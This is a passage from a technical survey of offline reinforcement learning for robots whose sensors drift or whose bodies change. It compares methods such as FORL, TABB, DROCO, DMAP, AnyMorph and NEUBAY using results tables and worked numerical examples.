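Ada and colleagues also varied the size of the constant offsets. With no offset, FORL did as well as the policy alone, so the correction does little harm when the sensors are accurate. At a quarter of the full offset, the other methods' scores had already dropped sharply, while FORL's declined gradually as the offsets grew. The results at these smaller offsets are more relevant to ordinary calibration errors.

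### The choice of base policy

FORL corrects the state before passing it to the policy, so it can work with a policy from any offline method. The next table compares four such methods, including RORL, which trains a policy to tolerate small errors in its observations.

| Base policy | maze2d-medium: alone | Forecast only | FORL | maze2d-large: alone | Forecast only | FORL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
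| Diffusion Q-learning | 10.0 | 37.2 | 74.1 | 3.5 | 7.1 | 38.8 |
| TD3+BC | 8.3 | 15.5 | 25.8 | 3.0 | 8.9 | 34.4 |
| IQL | 9.6 | 17.4 | 29.5 | 2.9 | 10.7 | 29.1 |
| RORL | 50.0 | 62.8 | 97.0 | 2.8 | 21.6 | 71.9 |

RORL and FORL work well together, probably because FORL removes most of the offset and RORL can tolerate the small error that remains. Some of the advantage may come from RORL being a better policy in these mazes to begin with.

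Ada and colleagues conclude that policies designed to withstand noise can't cope with changing offsets. The large maze results support this, since RORL alone scores no better there than the other policies. But in the medium maze, RORL alone scores 50.0, more than Diffusion Q-learning scores with forecasts, and on the Australian electricity data it scores higher without FORL (80.7) than with it (52.7).

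### Where FORL's assumptions can fail

Sensor errors can also grow with the quantity being measured. A worn sensor, for example, may read 10% too high. Movements then look 10% too long, and the offset no longer cancels. Ada and colleagues ran a preliminary test on maze2d-large in which the readings were both scaled and shifted. FORL averaged 34.0, compared with 7.7 for forecasting alone and only slightly below its own 38.8 with offsets alone. The drop is probably small because a collision still shows up as no movement, whatever the scale.

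More general distortions mix the readings. *Cognitive-Flexible Control via Latent Model Reorganization with Predictive Safety Guarantees* (2026) tests a controller on a system whose physics stays fixed while a matrix gradually distorts its measurements. At full strength, a state of (1, 0) adds an error of (0.35, −0.10) to the reading, and a state of (2, 0) adds twice as much. Because the error depends on the state, no single offset can correct it. The controller recovers by adjusting its model of how states produce measurements, which FORL can't do after training.

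FORL also assumes that the dynamics haven't changed. If its wheels slip, the robot in the corridor tries to move right and stays where it is, as it would at a wall. The diffusion model would then place it at a wall and infer the wrong offset. Wear can affect motors and sensors at the same time, so the two kinds of drift may well occur together, but none of FORL's tests combine them.

The recorded actions can cause a related problem. The behaviour policy had access to the true state when it chose them, so they give clues to where it was. If it always turned left at one junction, the diffusion model can learn to associate left turns with that junction. After deployment, the agent may turn left because its state estimate wrongly places it there, and the model could then treat the turn as evidence that the estimate is right. The same feedback can mislead COSPA's encoder, but Ada and colleagues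 didn't test for it.

The assumption that past offsets are available is the hardest to meet in practice. Lag-Llama needs one offset per episode, but a technician who recalibrates a robot every Friday learns only Friday's offset. Recalibration would also normally reset the offset, which interrupts the series. The assumption fits better where someone records an accurate reference measurement during each episode but can only compare it with the robot's readings later.

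Finally, the surroundings must contain something that distinguishes one place from another. In an empty field, the agent can make the same movements from every starting point, so the diffusion model can't narrow down its position and FORL has only the forecast to rely on. Even in a maze, the agent's movements help locate it only if it runs into a wall. FORL's policy heads for the goal as if the estimated state were correct and never touches a wall just to locate the agent, although one deliberate collision early in the episode could help more than a better forecast.

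### Using the other sensors

A walking robot has many sensors that partly duplicate one another. In *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift*, Lemmel, Wendel Garcia and colleagues (2026) use this duplication to recover from a faulty sensor without past offsets, forecasts or collisions. They train several recurrent networks on 50 recorded trajectories from an expert policy and hide a different random selection of sensors from each. If one sensor fails, the networks that never used it still work.

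Each network outputs an action and a variance that expresses its uncertainty, and the combined action gives more weight to networks with lower variance. Suppose one network outputs an action of 0.5 with a variance of 0.01, and another, affected by the faulty sensor, outputs −0.5 with a variance of 0.09. The second gets a weight of 0.01/(0.01 + 0.09) = 0.1, so the combined action is 0.4. After every step, all the networks train towards the combined action, and those with the highest variance change the most.

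Lemmel and colleagues added a constant 0.1 to one leg-angle reading of a simulated four-legged robot. None of the network ensembles controlling it could walk without further training. After 100 episodes of further training, ensembles whose members saw 50% or 70% of the sensors recovered almost their original performance, but an ensemble whose members saw every sensor did not recover. When a sensor failed completely, recovery was only partial. In a third test, noise slowly increased until a running robot collapsed, and the robot travelled farther if its networks kept training.

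The method depends on misled networks being uncertain. But a network can also be confidently wrong about readings unlike any in its training data, and the ensemble would then train towards that network's mistake. Lemmel and colleagues haven't tested the method on mixed faults in several sensors or on a physical robot. The networks also need time to adapt, so an offset that changes before every episode, as FORL's do, might be gone before they adjust. In FORL's mazes, both position coordinates are wrong, so a network that ignored them would have little else to navigate by.

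## What happens when the agent's body changes?

If a robot's leg bends or a joint jams, the robot keeps the same sensors and motors, and only the effects of its actions change. The hidden parameter is then a length or a joint limit, and the methods described so far can apply. COSPA, for example, was applied to a robot whose legs varied in length.

A robot that loses a leg also loses that leg's sensors and motors. The standard simulated four-legged robot has two motors per leg, so its policy network outputs eight forces. With three legs, the robot needs only six and receives fewer sensor readings. An ordinary network has a fixed number of inputs and outputs, so it doesn't fit the new body. An engineer could work around this by replacing the missing readings with zeros and ignoring two of the outputs. But that doesn't help a robot that gains a gripper, because the network has no inputs or outputs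 for the new part.

### DMAP: the same parts in different sizes

Chiappa, Marin Vargas and Mathis (2022), in *DMAP*, trained robots online to run with bodies whose parts varied in length and thickness. DMAP processes the recent history of each sensor and motor command separately, turning history $i$ into a vector $v_i$. Each joint $j$ then gets its own summary of the body,

$$e_j=\sum_i K_{ij}\,v_i$$

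where the weights $K_{ij}$ are positive and add up to 1 for each joint. The network recomputes these attention weights at every step from the recent history, so an ankle's controller can rely on the foot sensor at one moment and the hip sensor at another. A separate small network controls each joint, using the joint's summary, the current state and the previous action.

Chiappa and colleagues drew a new body at random for each training episode and kept it until the episode ended. They then tested each policy on 100 new bodies. The table gives the mean returns when parts could be up to 50% larger or smaller than normal. The last column gives the returns after they removed the summaries from the trained policy.

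| Robot | Oracle | DMAP | DMAP without summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged | 974 | 960 | 881 |
| Half-cheetah | 668 | 669 | 507 |
| Walker | 625 | 743 | 341 |
| Hopper | 919 | 953 | 482 |

DMAP did about as well as the oracle, and slightly better on bodies outside the training range. A blind policy was competitive when sizes varied by only 10%, but fell behind at 30% and 50%. Some bodies are hard to run with even when the policy knows their measurements. The oracle's return on the four-legged robot was 2,148 with 10% variation, more than twice the figure in the table.

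The bodies came in no particular order, so DMAP never had to track gradual change. Its Q-function also received the true body measurements during training. A simulator can supply these, but logs from a robot that is wearing out usually don't contain them.

### AnyMorph: different numbers of parts

*AnyMorph* (Trabucco, Phielipp and Berseth, 2022) replaced the fixed-size network with a transformer, which accepts sequences of any length. Every sensor and motor has a token, an identifying number that selects a learned vector. The transformer takes in one item per sensor, containing the sensor's vector and current reading, and outputs one force per motor. To remove a leg, an engineer removes its tokens from the sequences. Earlier methods needed a diagram showing which limbs connect and which sensors belong to each limb, but AnyMorph learns what it needs about these relationships from the reward.

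Trabucco and colleagues trained their method online on groups of 3 to 32 simulated bodies and tested it on seven held-out bodies. Its average return on these was 16% higher than that of earlier methods, and 32% higher after training on the most varied group. During training, it did worse than an earlier method only on the three-body hopper group. It also lost less performance when the researchers replaced some sensor readings with random noise.

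AnyMorph still needs someone to supply the tokens for each new body, and it would have no trained vector for a new kind of motor. Its policy also receives only the current readings, so it can't use past ones to work out that a leg has become longer. DMAP and AnyMorph therefore solve different parts of the problem, and both need to practise on many bodies, which an offline learner can't do.

### Learning from the old body's data

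After a repair or an accident, an operator may have years of logs from the old body and only a few minutes from the new one. Cross-domain offline learning uses a large dataset from a source (the old body) to help train a policy for a target with little data (the new body).

Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ODRL*, built a benchmark for this problem. For each of four simulated robots, it has 20 altered versions:

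- **Friction and gravity:** each is 0.1, 0.5, 2 or 5 times its normal value.
- **Joints:** a joint loses part of its range. The four-legged robot's hips normally turn 30° either way, and the three levels of damage limit them to 24°, 15° or 6°.
- **Body:** a part changes size. For example, the four-legged robot's legs shrink to 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2 times their normal size.

The benchmark also includes a robot hand with stiff or shortened fingers and mazes with altered layouts. The target dataset for each robot or hand contains only 5,000 transitions, or five episodes of 1,000 steps. Lyu and colleagues kept it this small because with plenty of target data, an ordinary offline method might not need the source data.

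Suppose the four-legged robot's hips can now turn only 6°. In one transition from the old log, a hip is at 5°, its motor pushes outward, and the hip reaches 12°. With the new body, the same push would stop at 6°. If the learner pools the old and new data, the Q-function will value the push as if it still produced a long stride. But a movement from 0° to 4° is still possible, so discarding the whole old log would waste useful data.

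### Filtering transitions and penalising rewards

A filter keeps only the old transitions that resemble the new body's behaviour. IGDF does this with a learned measure of similarity, while OTDF uses optimal transport, which measures how far one set of transitions would have to move to match another. Both filters should reject the movement to 12°.

However, the most similar data may not be the most useful. *Efficient Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics- and Value-Aligned Data Filtering* (Qiao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) showed this with a source dataset that was half random movements by a hopping robot with the target's body and half expert movements by one with a larger head. IGDF kept only the random movements, and its policy scored 39. The paper's filter, DVDF, also considers how good each action was. It kept some of the expert data, and its policy scored 67.

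DARA, a method from 2022, keeps all the data but lowers the reward of suspicious transitions. It trains two classifiers to guess which body a sample came from. One sees the whole transition, and the other sees only the state and action. The penalty is

$$\delta=\log\frac{q(\text{old}\mid s,a,s')}{q(\text{new}\mid s,a,s')}-\log\frac{q(\text{old}\mid s,a)}{q(\text{new}\mid s,a)}$$

and the learner uses $r-0.1\,\delta$ as the reward. If both classifiers are perfect, $\delta$ equals $\log(T_{\text{old}}/T_{\text{new}})$, the logarithm of how much more likely the outcome was with the old body.

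The second term corrects for differences in behaviour. Suppose outward pushes make up a larger share of the old log, so both classifiers assign a 90% probability that the movement from 0° to 4° came from the old body. The two terms then cancel, and the reward stays the same. For the movement to 12°, if the first classifier assigns a 99.9% probability to the old body and the second assigns 50%, $\delta$ is 6.9 and the reward falls by 0.69.

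In theory, an impossible transition has an infinite penalty, but the version of DARA in ODRL caps $\delta$ at 10, so the reward can fall by at most 1. If the logged stride leads to a state that looks much more valuable than any the new body can reach, the agent will still overestimate the push's value.

### Correcting the value update

Liu and Long (2026), in *Target-Aligned Bellman Backup for Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compare the values of outcomes instead of the outcomes themselves. Their method, TABB, trains a network to predict the reward $\hat r$ and next state $\hat s'$ that the new body would have produced from the same state and action. The mismatch is the difference between the two resulting Bellman targets:

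$$m=\big|\,(r+\gamma V(s'))-(\hat r+\gamma V(\hat s'))\,\big|$$

Each old transition then gets a weight proportional to $e^{-m}$ when the Q-function trains. (TABB computes the values from encoded states, which this formula leaves out.)

For example, suppose the movement to 12° earned a reward of 1 and led to a state worth 50, while the new body would earn 0.6 and reach a state worth 47. With $\gamma=0.99$, the targets are 50.5 and 47.1, a mismatch of about 3.4. TABB gives this transition about 1/29 of the weight it would give a transition with no mismatch. DARA's largest penalty would lower the first target only to 49.5. If stopping at 6° were just as good as reaching 12°, TABB would keep the transition at full weight, because the difference wouldn't affect the value.

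The weights depend on the units of the reward. If every reward were ten times as large, the mismatch would be 34 and the transition would have practically no influence.

Liu and Long proved that the true error in the target is at most $m+(1+\gamma L)\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ bounds the prediction network's error and $L$ limits how quickly $V$ changes between states. The guarantee therefore weakens as the network's predictions get worse. The network trains first on both datasets and then on the new data alone. In their experiments, old transitions outnumber new ones by 200 to 1. If the network still predicts that the hip will reach 12°, the mismatch is zero and the impossible transition keeps its full weight.

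### TABB's results

The experiments used a million source transitions and 5,000 target transitions. The table shows the tasks in which the agent's body changed. A score of 0 matches a random policy and a score of 100 matches an expert one. Each score is an average over five training runs. "Pooled IQL" trains IQL on both datasets.

| Robot | Change | Pooled IQL | DARA | OTDF | TABB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
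| Half-cheetah | Part size | 30.0 | 26.6 | 39.1 | 44.0 |
| Half-cheetah | Joint range | 12.3 | 10.6 | 40.2 | 42.0 |
| Hopper | Part size | 13.5 | 13.5 | 11.0 | 63.5 |
| Hopper | Joint range | 58.7 | 43.9 | 65.6 | 66.2 |
| Walker | Part size | 23.0 | 23.3 | 50.5 | 47.2 |
| Walker | Joint range | 34.3 | 35.2 | 49.6 | 50.2 |
| Four-legged | Part size | 38.7 | 41.3 | 39.4 | 41.8 |
| Four-legged | Joint range | 50.0 | 42.3 | 55.4 | 53.9 |

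TABB's total score is 584.2 when four friction tasks are included, compared with 451.2 for the best earlier method, MOBODY, which generates extra data for the target. On the eight body changes alone, TABB scored 408.8 and the next best method, OTDF, scored 350.8. Almost all of that lead comes from the hopper whose parts changed size. Without that task, TABB's total is 345.3 and OTDF's is 339.8, so TABB's advantage over a good filter is small for most of these body changes. DARA did worse overall than pooling the data. TABB's lead was more consistent on the robot hand. It had the best score on seven of eight tasks there, and its total was 453.4, compared with 333.2 for MOBODY.

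TABB uses the old data only to train the Q-function, and its policy imitates only actions from the new body. When Liu and Long let the policy imitate old actions too, the score fell from 41.7 to 9.3 on the half-cheetah and from 64.6 to 23.4 on the hopper, both with limited joints, but rose slightly on the four-legged robot with resized parts. Data from an old body can apparently help a learner judge actions even when those actions are bad to copy.

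Like the methods it is compared with here, TABB assumes that both bodies have the same states and actions. It therefore can't transfer data from a four-legged robot to a three-legged one without a workaround such as filling in zeros.

### DROCO: preparing for further wear

A robot's body may keep deteriorating after the target data has been collected. In *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts*, Qiao, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured the effect by training a hopper with IGDF, then restricting its joints further during testing. The score fell by 41% at the medium level of damage and 72% at the hard level. The losses were larger with only a tenth of the target data.

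Their method, DROCO, trains several networks on the target data to predict the next state. For each source transition, it lowers the Bellman target towards the worst of their predictions:

$$r+\gamma\Big[V(s')-\beta\big(V(s')-\min_i V(\hat s'_i)\big)\Big]$$

If the logged next state has a value of 50 and the predicted ones have values of 47, 46 and 44, then $\beta=1$ replaces the 50 with 44, while $\beta=0.5$ replaces it with 47. An action keeps a high value only if every network predicts that it leads to a good state. The best $\beta$ differed between tasks.

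In the main experiments, the target was the standard robot, and the source data came from robots with altered joints. DROCO's scores totaled 1,105.2 over 16 datasets, compared with 969.8 for OTDF. In Liu and Long's tests with 5,000 target transitions, DROCO totaled 283.4 over the eight body changes, well below OTDF.

Qiao and colleagues also changed the body after training. On the one half-cheetah dataset reported in the main text, OTDF scored higher than DROCO before the change (79.6 against 67.4) but lower after it. The mildest joint restriction cut DROCO's score by 19% and OTDF's by more than half. The mildest change in body size cut DROCO's score by 42%, to about 39, and OTDF's by 62%, to about 30.

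### Does crossing one gap help with gradual change?

In ODRL, each of the three levels of hip damage is a separate task with its own target dataset. No policy has to adapt as the hip's limit shrinks from 30° to 24°, 15° and then 6°, as it would if the joint were gradually wearing out. A learner could therefore succeed at all three levels without being able to detect that the limit had changed.

The size of the gap doesn't reliably indicate the difficulty either. Lyu and colleagues found that almost all methods did quite well on the four-legged robot with the most restricted ankles, so success on a large gap doesn't guarantee success on the smaller ones along the way. DROCO's 42% loss is more direct evidence, since a policy that had already learned from two bodies lost that much after one more mild change.

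Gradual change also makes it harder to collect target data. Collecting 5,000 transitions takes five episodes. If the hip's limit shrinks by 0.1° per episode, all five come from almost the same body. At 3° per episode, the limit is 12° smaller in the last episode than in the first, so the dataset doesn't represent a single target body.

A log that includes intermediate bodies could help a model predict how an unseen body will move. Suppose the log contains hips that stop at 24° and at 15°. Together, they show that the hip moves freely until it reaches a limit, and that only the limit changes. A model that takes the limit as an input could apply this rule to a hip that stops at 6°, even though the log contains no such hip. In the log, the same push from 14° sometimes moves the hip to 18° and sometimes only to 15°, and a model without this input has to treat the difference as noise.

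Mixing data from different bodies can also distort judgements about which actions were good. If a damaged robot can run at a speed of at most 2 and a healthy one at 5, a run at 2 is perfect for the first and poor for the second. Qiao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Value Alignment and Assignment in Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call this error value misassignment. Their method, V2A, infers which dynamics produced each trajectory and evaluates its actions by the standard of that body. In a demonstration with a half-cheetah, V2A scored 63 and DVDF scored 46. However, half the source data came from an expert with exactly the target body, so V2A mainly had to identify that half.

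Some indirect evidence suggests that training on varied bodies helps. DROCO performed better with new joint limits than with new body sizes, which Qiao and colleagues attribute to source data that contained altered joints but no altered sizes. DMAP and AnyMorph also learned from many bodies and could control new ones, although both trained online.

None of these experiments uses the order in which the bodies appeared. V2A's theory assumes a fixed number of separate groups, whereas a robot that is wearing out may have a slightly different body in every episode. Even if V2A identified each body correctly, predicting the next one would require a forecasting method such as COSPA.

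## Can one fixed policy cope without adapting?

A robot with a worn hip wouldn't need to infer how far the joint still turns if it had a policy that worked acceptably for any range of motion. Such a fixed policy needs no context encoder or forecast, so it can't act on a wrong estimate of the hidden parameter.

Sometimes a fixed policy does about as well as one that adapts. The best cart-pole policy was the same for every pole, and the blind policy did about as well as the oracle on Ant-Weight. More often, a fixed policy is a compromise, and the designer has to decide what to optimise. Suppose a load weighs 1 or 2, its speed is the push divided by its weight, and the agent must use the same push for both weights to aim for a speed of 1. If nine loads in ten weigh 1, a push of 1.03 gives the smallest average squared error, but it moves the heavy load at about half the target speed. A push of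 1.33 gives the smallest worst-case error, moving the light load a third too fast and the heavy one a third too slowly.

### Training on randomised conditions

Domain randomisation optimises the average. It trains a policy $\pi$ in a simulator whose physical settings $\mu$ vary at random, and maximises

$$\mathbb E_{\mu\sim\rho}\Big[\,\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t r_t\,\Big|\,\pi,\mu\Big]\Big]$$

where the designer chooses the distribution $\rho$ to cover the conditions that the policy may meet. Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, used this method to train a robot arm to push a puck to a target. They varied 95 settings, including the mass of each part of the arm and the friction of the puck. The policy then worked on a real arm without further training. Most settings stayed constant for a whole episode, and only the sensor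 noise and the delay between actions changed at every step.

Randomisation can also cover what a robot sees. *VIRAL* (2025) trained a humanoid robot with varied materials, lighting and camera positions. When it was trained without any of this variation, its success rate was 35.1% lower. The test used a simulator with all the variations switched on, so it measured robustness to the kinds of change that the full method had trained on.

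In both projects, policies with a memory of recent steps did better than memoryless ones. In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and Jin (2021) also stress the importance of memory on theoretical grounds. A policy with memory can adapt even though its weights are fixed, as with in-context reinforcement learning.

Memory can help even if the policy never works out which conditions it is in. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization*, give an example in which a controller has to keep an error $x$ near zero:

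$$x_{t+1}=a\,x_t+u_t,\qquad a=1.1\ \text{or}\ -1.1$$

Without control, the error grows by 10% per step, and it also changes sign each step if $a$ is negative. A memoryless linear controller $u_t=kx_t$ multiplies the error by $a+k$ at each step, and no single $k$ keeps $|a+k|$ below 1 for both values of $a$. But the rule $u_t=-0.21\,x_{t-1}$ drives the error toward zero for both. Two steps without control multiply the error by $a^2=1.21$ whatever the sign of $a$, so the controller can use the previous error to decide which way to push without knowing that sign.

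This rule works in either environment alone but not when they alternate rapidly. If $a$ switches between 1.1 and −1.1 at every step, the error grows by about 60% every two steps under the rule, compared with 21% without control. So training a policy on many constant environments doesn't guarantee that it will cope when conditions change during an episode.

An offline learner usually has no simulator to randomise, which is why Yang, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *RORL*, call domain randomisation impractical in offline learning. A log collected under many different conditions can partly substitute for it, but covers only the conditions that happened to occur.

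### Planning for the worst change

Worst-case methods choose the policy whose return is highest in the least favourable environment of a given set. Under drift, the set should grow with time. Lecarpentier and Rachelson (2019), in *Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes, a Worst-Case Approach using Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the dynamics can change only at a limited rate:

$$W_1\big(p_t(\cdot\mid s,a),\,p_{t_0}(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\le L_p\,|t-t_0|$$

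Here $p_t$ gives the probability of each next state at time $t$, and $L_p$ is the maximum rate at which these probabilities change. $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. A similar limit applies to the rewards.

The RATS algorithm searches a tree of possible futures. It assumes that the agent will take the best action at each step and that the environment will then change in the worst way the limit allows. RATS receives an accurate model of present conditions before every decision, so it is uncertain only about the future. An offline agent has, at best, an accurate model of conditions at the end of the log, and its uncertainty keeps growing after that.

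Suppose the load in the running example weighs 1.50 when the log ends, and its mass can change by at most 0.01 per episode. After 10 episodes it weighs between 1.40 and 1.60, and a push of 1.49 is at most 7% off. After 50 episodes it weighs between 1.00 and 2.00, and even the best single push can be 33% off. If the operator knows that loads only get heavier, the range after 50 episodes is 1.50 to 2.00, and the best push is at most 14% off. A worst-case policy therefore needs realistic limits on the direction of change as well as its rate.

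### Missing data and changed dynamics

Conservative offline methods such as CQL are robust in a different sense. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, describe the idea behind them as a worst-case problem,

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{m\in\mathfrak M_D} J(\pi,m)$$

where $J(\pi,m)$ is the return of policy $\pi$ in environment $m$, and $\mathfrak M_D$ contains the environments that are consistent with the dataset. These environments agree about the actions in the log and differ only where data is lacking.

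Suppose the log contains thousands of pushes between 1 and 1.5, all on a load of mass 1.2. A push of 1.2 then gives a speed of 1 in every environment in the set. The result of a push of 3 differs between environments, so a conservative agent avoids it. If the load's mass later changes to 2, the true environment isn't in the set, so the agent has no protection against the heavier load.

RORL adds protection against small errors in the observations. Yang and colleagues found that even tiny errors could change CQL's Q-values enough to cause a large drop in returns. RORL therefore compares the Q-value of a logged action in the recorded state $s$ with its value in a slightly altered state $\hat s$. With $\delta=Q(\hat s,a)-Q(s,a)$, training reduces

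$$\max_{\hat s\ \text{near}\ s}\Big[(1-\tau)\max(\delta,0)^2+\tau\min(\delta,0)^2\Big]$$

With $\tau$ below 0.5, the loss penalises an overestimate in the altered state more than an underestimate. A similar loss keeps the policy's actions from changing abruptly between neighbouring states.

Smoothing alone could spread high values to states outside the data. RORL therefore trains ten Q-functions and lowers the values of unfamiliar states and actions when the Q-functions disagree about them. In a test on a walking robot, removing this penalty hurt robustness more than removing either smoothing loss.

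RORL averaged 85.7 on 15 standard datasets with accurate observations, compared with 70.2 for CQL and 82.9 for EDAC, which also uses many Q-functions. RORL was also more robust than EDAC when Yang and colleagues added observation errors chosen to do the most damage.

The physics never changed in these tests. Smoothing keeps the agent's actions similar when its readings are slightly wrong, as they are after FORL's corrections. But if the load gets heavier, the agent needs to act differently even though its readings are correct. Yang and colleagues mention earlier online work in which training with disturbed actions also made policies robust to changed physics, but RORL disturbs only the observations.

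### When a trial is better than a compromise

Suppose an agent has ten steps and is in one of two equally likely worlds. Action A gives a reward of 1 in world one and 0 in world two. Action B gives the reverse, and action C gives 0.6 in both.

| Policy | World one | World two | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Always C | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Try A once, then choose A or B | 10 | 9 | 9.5 |

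C is the best fixed action, both on average and in the worst case. But an agent that tries A first and then chooses based on the reward does better than C in both worlds. The first reward shows which world the agent is in, so the agent loses at most one step's reward.

This result depends on several conditions. If the agent sees no rewards, it can't learn from the trial and should choose C. If the evidence is unreliable and the agent identifies the right world with probability $p$ at each step, it earns $p$ per step on average, so it does better than always choosing C only if $p$ is above 0.6. The harm from a bad trial also matters. If choosing A in world two did damage worth 7 or more, the agent would do no better on average by trying it than by always choosing C. This is a strong reason to use a fixed policy on a machine that one bad action could break.

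Now suppose the world can switch between steps. An agent that always chooses the best action for the world it has just observed loses 1 for each switch, so it averages 6.5 with three switches and 5.5 with four. If a switch has probability $h$ before each of the last nine steps, the agent averages $9.5-9h$ and beats C when $h$ is below about 0.39. When $h$ is above about 0.61, it can beat C by expecting a switch every time. C is the best choice only in between, when the last observation does little to predict the next step.

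### The epistemic POMDP

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) formalised this kind of uncertainty as the epistemic POMDP ("epistemic" means that the uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge). Given the training data $D$, several environments $M$ are possible, each with probability $P(M\mid D)$. At the start of an episode, the agent enters one of them without knowing which, so the problem is partially observable even if the agent sees the whole state.

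In general, the best policy for this problem depends on the agent's experience so far. It may also choose actions that aren't the best in any of the possible environments, such as C, which would be the right choice if the agent had only one step.

In one experiment, an agent saw an image and had to guess its label, losing 1 point for each wrong guess until it was right. A standard algorithm, DQN, learned to give one answer per image. If that answer was wrong for a new image, the agent repeated it until the episode ended. Suppose an image has two possible labels, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. An agent that remembers its failed guess makes 0.2 wrong guesses on average. An agent without memory does best by guessing at random, choosing the more likely label two thirds of the time, and makes 0.8 wrong guesses on average.

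Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022) applied this reasoning to offline learning in *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive*. They proved that the best memoryless policy can do far worse than the best adaptive one, so caution cannot generally replace adaptation. Suppose a dataset contains many trips on a main road and only a few on a shorter side street. A conservative agent always takes the main road, while an adaptive agent can try the side street and turn back if it is blocked.

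To act well, the agent needs only the current state and its belief about the environment. It updates this belief by Bayes' rule, like the ideal agent that Run and Ding describe.

### Bayesian offline learning in experiments

Ni, Derman and colleagues' algorithm, NEUBAY, trains 100 world models on the same dataset and treats them as candidate environments. A policy with memory is trained in one randomly chosen model at a time to maximise its average return over all of them. In a simple test with two slot machines, the data covered only one, which paid out half the time. A sufficiently conservative agent never tried the other machine. The Bayesian agent tried it briefly, which reduced its return a little when that machine was worse and raised it much more when it was better.

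Without a penalty on untried actions, overestimated Q-values become a problem again. NEUBAY addresses this with long imagined runs. A target based on $H$ imagined steps adds up $H$ predicted rewards and weights the final Q-value by $\gamma^H$. With $\gamma=0.99$, that weight is 0.95 after 5 steps but 0.08 after 256. NEUBAY ends a run when the models' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the dataset, and runs often lasted for hundreds of steps. With a lower threshold, and so shorter runs, Q-values rose far too high and performance often collapsed.

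| Group of tasks | NEUBAY | Best conservative method* |
|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| D4RL robot hand | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| D4RL ant mazes | 28.8 | 64.9 |

*\*For the robot hand and ant mazes, the best conservative method that uses a world model.*

NEUBAY did worse on average in every group, but it set new records on 7 of the 33 datasets. It ranked among the best methods on 10 of the 18 datasets with low-quality behaviour or moderately broad coverage, but on only 3 of the 15 with medium-quality behaviour and narrow coverage. Logs from one well-tuned controller resemble those 15 datasets.

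Memory helped less than the theory might suggest. When the policy saw only the current state, the average score fell from 80.1 to 75.8 on D4RL locomotion but rose from 64.7 to 66.8 on NeoRL. The agent was tested in the same environment that had produced the data, so it may have had little to learn about it during an episode. Ni, Derman and colleagues chose two settings for each dataset by testing policies in the true environment, which is common in this field but impossible for an operator who has only a log.

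*Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Fellows, Wibault and colleagues, 2025) chooses the settings from the log alone. Its method, SOReL, runs a policy in many plausible models and uses the median return to predict the policy's real performance. The average error was less than a quarter of a standard evaluation method's. The paper also proves that, under certain conditions, the loss from not knowing the environment shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$ for $N$ observations. But the proof assumes that all the data comes from one unchanging environment. If the environment drifts, a longer log might just contain more outdated data.

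RefPlan, the method in *Reflect-then-Plan* (Jeong, Wang and colleagues, 2025), has been tested under changed dynamics. It uses a recurrent encoder like VariBAD's to turn the episode so far into a belief about the environment, then draws several latents from this belief. For each latent, a learned model predicts the returns of many short action sequences proposed by an offline policy. RefPlan averages these sequences, giving more weight to those with higher predicted returns, and then averages the results over the latents. It replans at every step.

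The table shows returns for a simulated half-cheetah. The base policy, MAPLE, already has a memory. LOOP plans with learned models but doesn't maintain a belief about the environment.

| Change | MAPLE alone | With LOOP | With RefPlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled joint | 5,295 | 6,088 | 6,190 |
| Hill | 327 | 950 | 1,224 |
| Gentle slope | 1,087 | 2,363 | 2,435 |
| Steep slope | 2,123 | 3,245 | 6,238 |
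| Field | 1,205 | 2,774 | 3,345 |

RefPlan did best in every test, but its performance still dropped notably under the changed conditions. Much of its gain came from planning, since LOOP also improved on MAPLE in every test. The belief made a large difference on the steep slope but very little on the gentle slope or with the disabled joint. Jeong and colleagues report no error margins for these returns, and they tested separate changes, not one that gradually gets worse.

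In their 2026 position paper, Ni and colleagues argue that offline training should produce an "adaptive policy prior", a starting policy that can still improve after deployment. It needs to have memory, explore uncertain actions, and correct its mistakes. They point out that such a policy can still avoid risks. The paper contains no experiments, but it identifies a gap in many existing methods, which have memory yet confine the agent to behaviour in the dataset.

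### Beliefs that assume nothing changes

The epistemic POMDP assumes that the environment stays the same for the whole episode, and the methods based on it make similar assumptions. NEUBAY uses one world model for each imagined run, so its policy is never trained on a change partway through. RefPlan's training pulls each new belief towards the previous one without allowing for a change in between.

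Under drift, an agent with such a belief becomes overconfident. The earlier log contains 50 estimates of a rising mass, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. An agent that believes the mass is constant averages them to get about 1.255, and calculates a standard deviation of $0.1/\sqrt{50}$, or 0.014, for this average. The mass in episode 51 is 1.51, so the agent is wrong by 18 of its own standard deviations. A longer log would increase the error and make the agent more certain.

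A model of change prevents this. Suppose the agent believes that the mass changes by a random amount with standard deviation $q$ after each episode. It then adds $q^2$ to the variance $P$ of its belief before using the next estimate, which gets a weight of

$$\frac{P}{P+0.1^2}$$

If the mass is constant, $P$ shrinks towards zero and new estimates eventually have almost no effect. If $q$ is positive, $P$ stops shrinking and the agent keeps learning.

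| Belief about the mass | Average error in episode 51 | Standard deviation according to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| It never changes | 0.255 | 0.014 |
| It changes randomly, $q=0.01$ | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| It changes randomly, $q=0.03$ | 0.04 | 0.06 |

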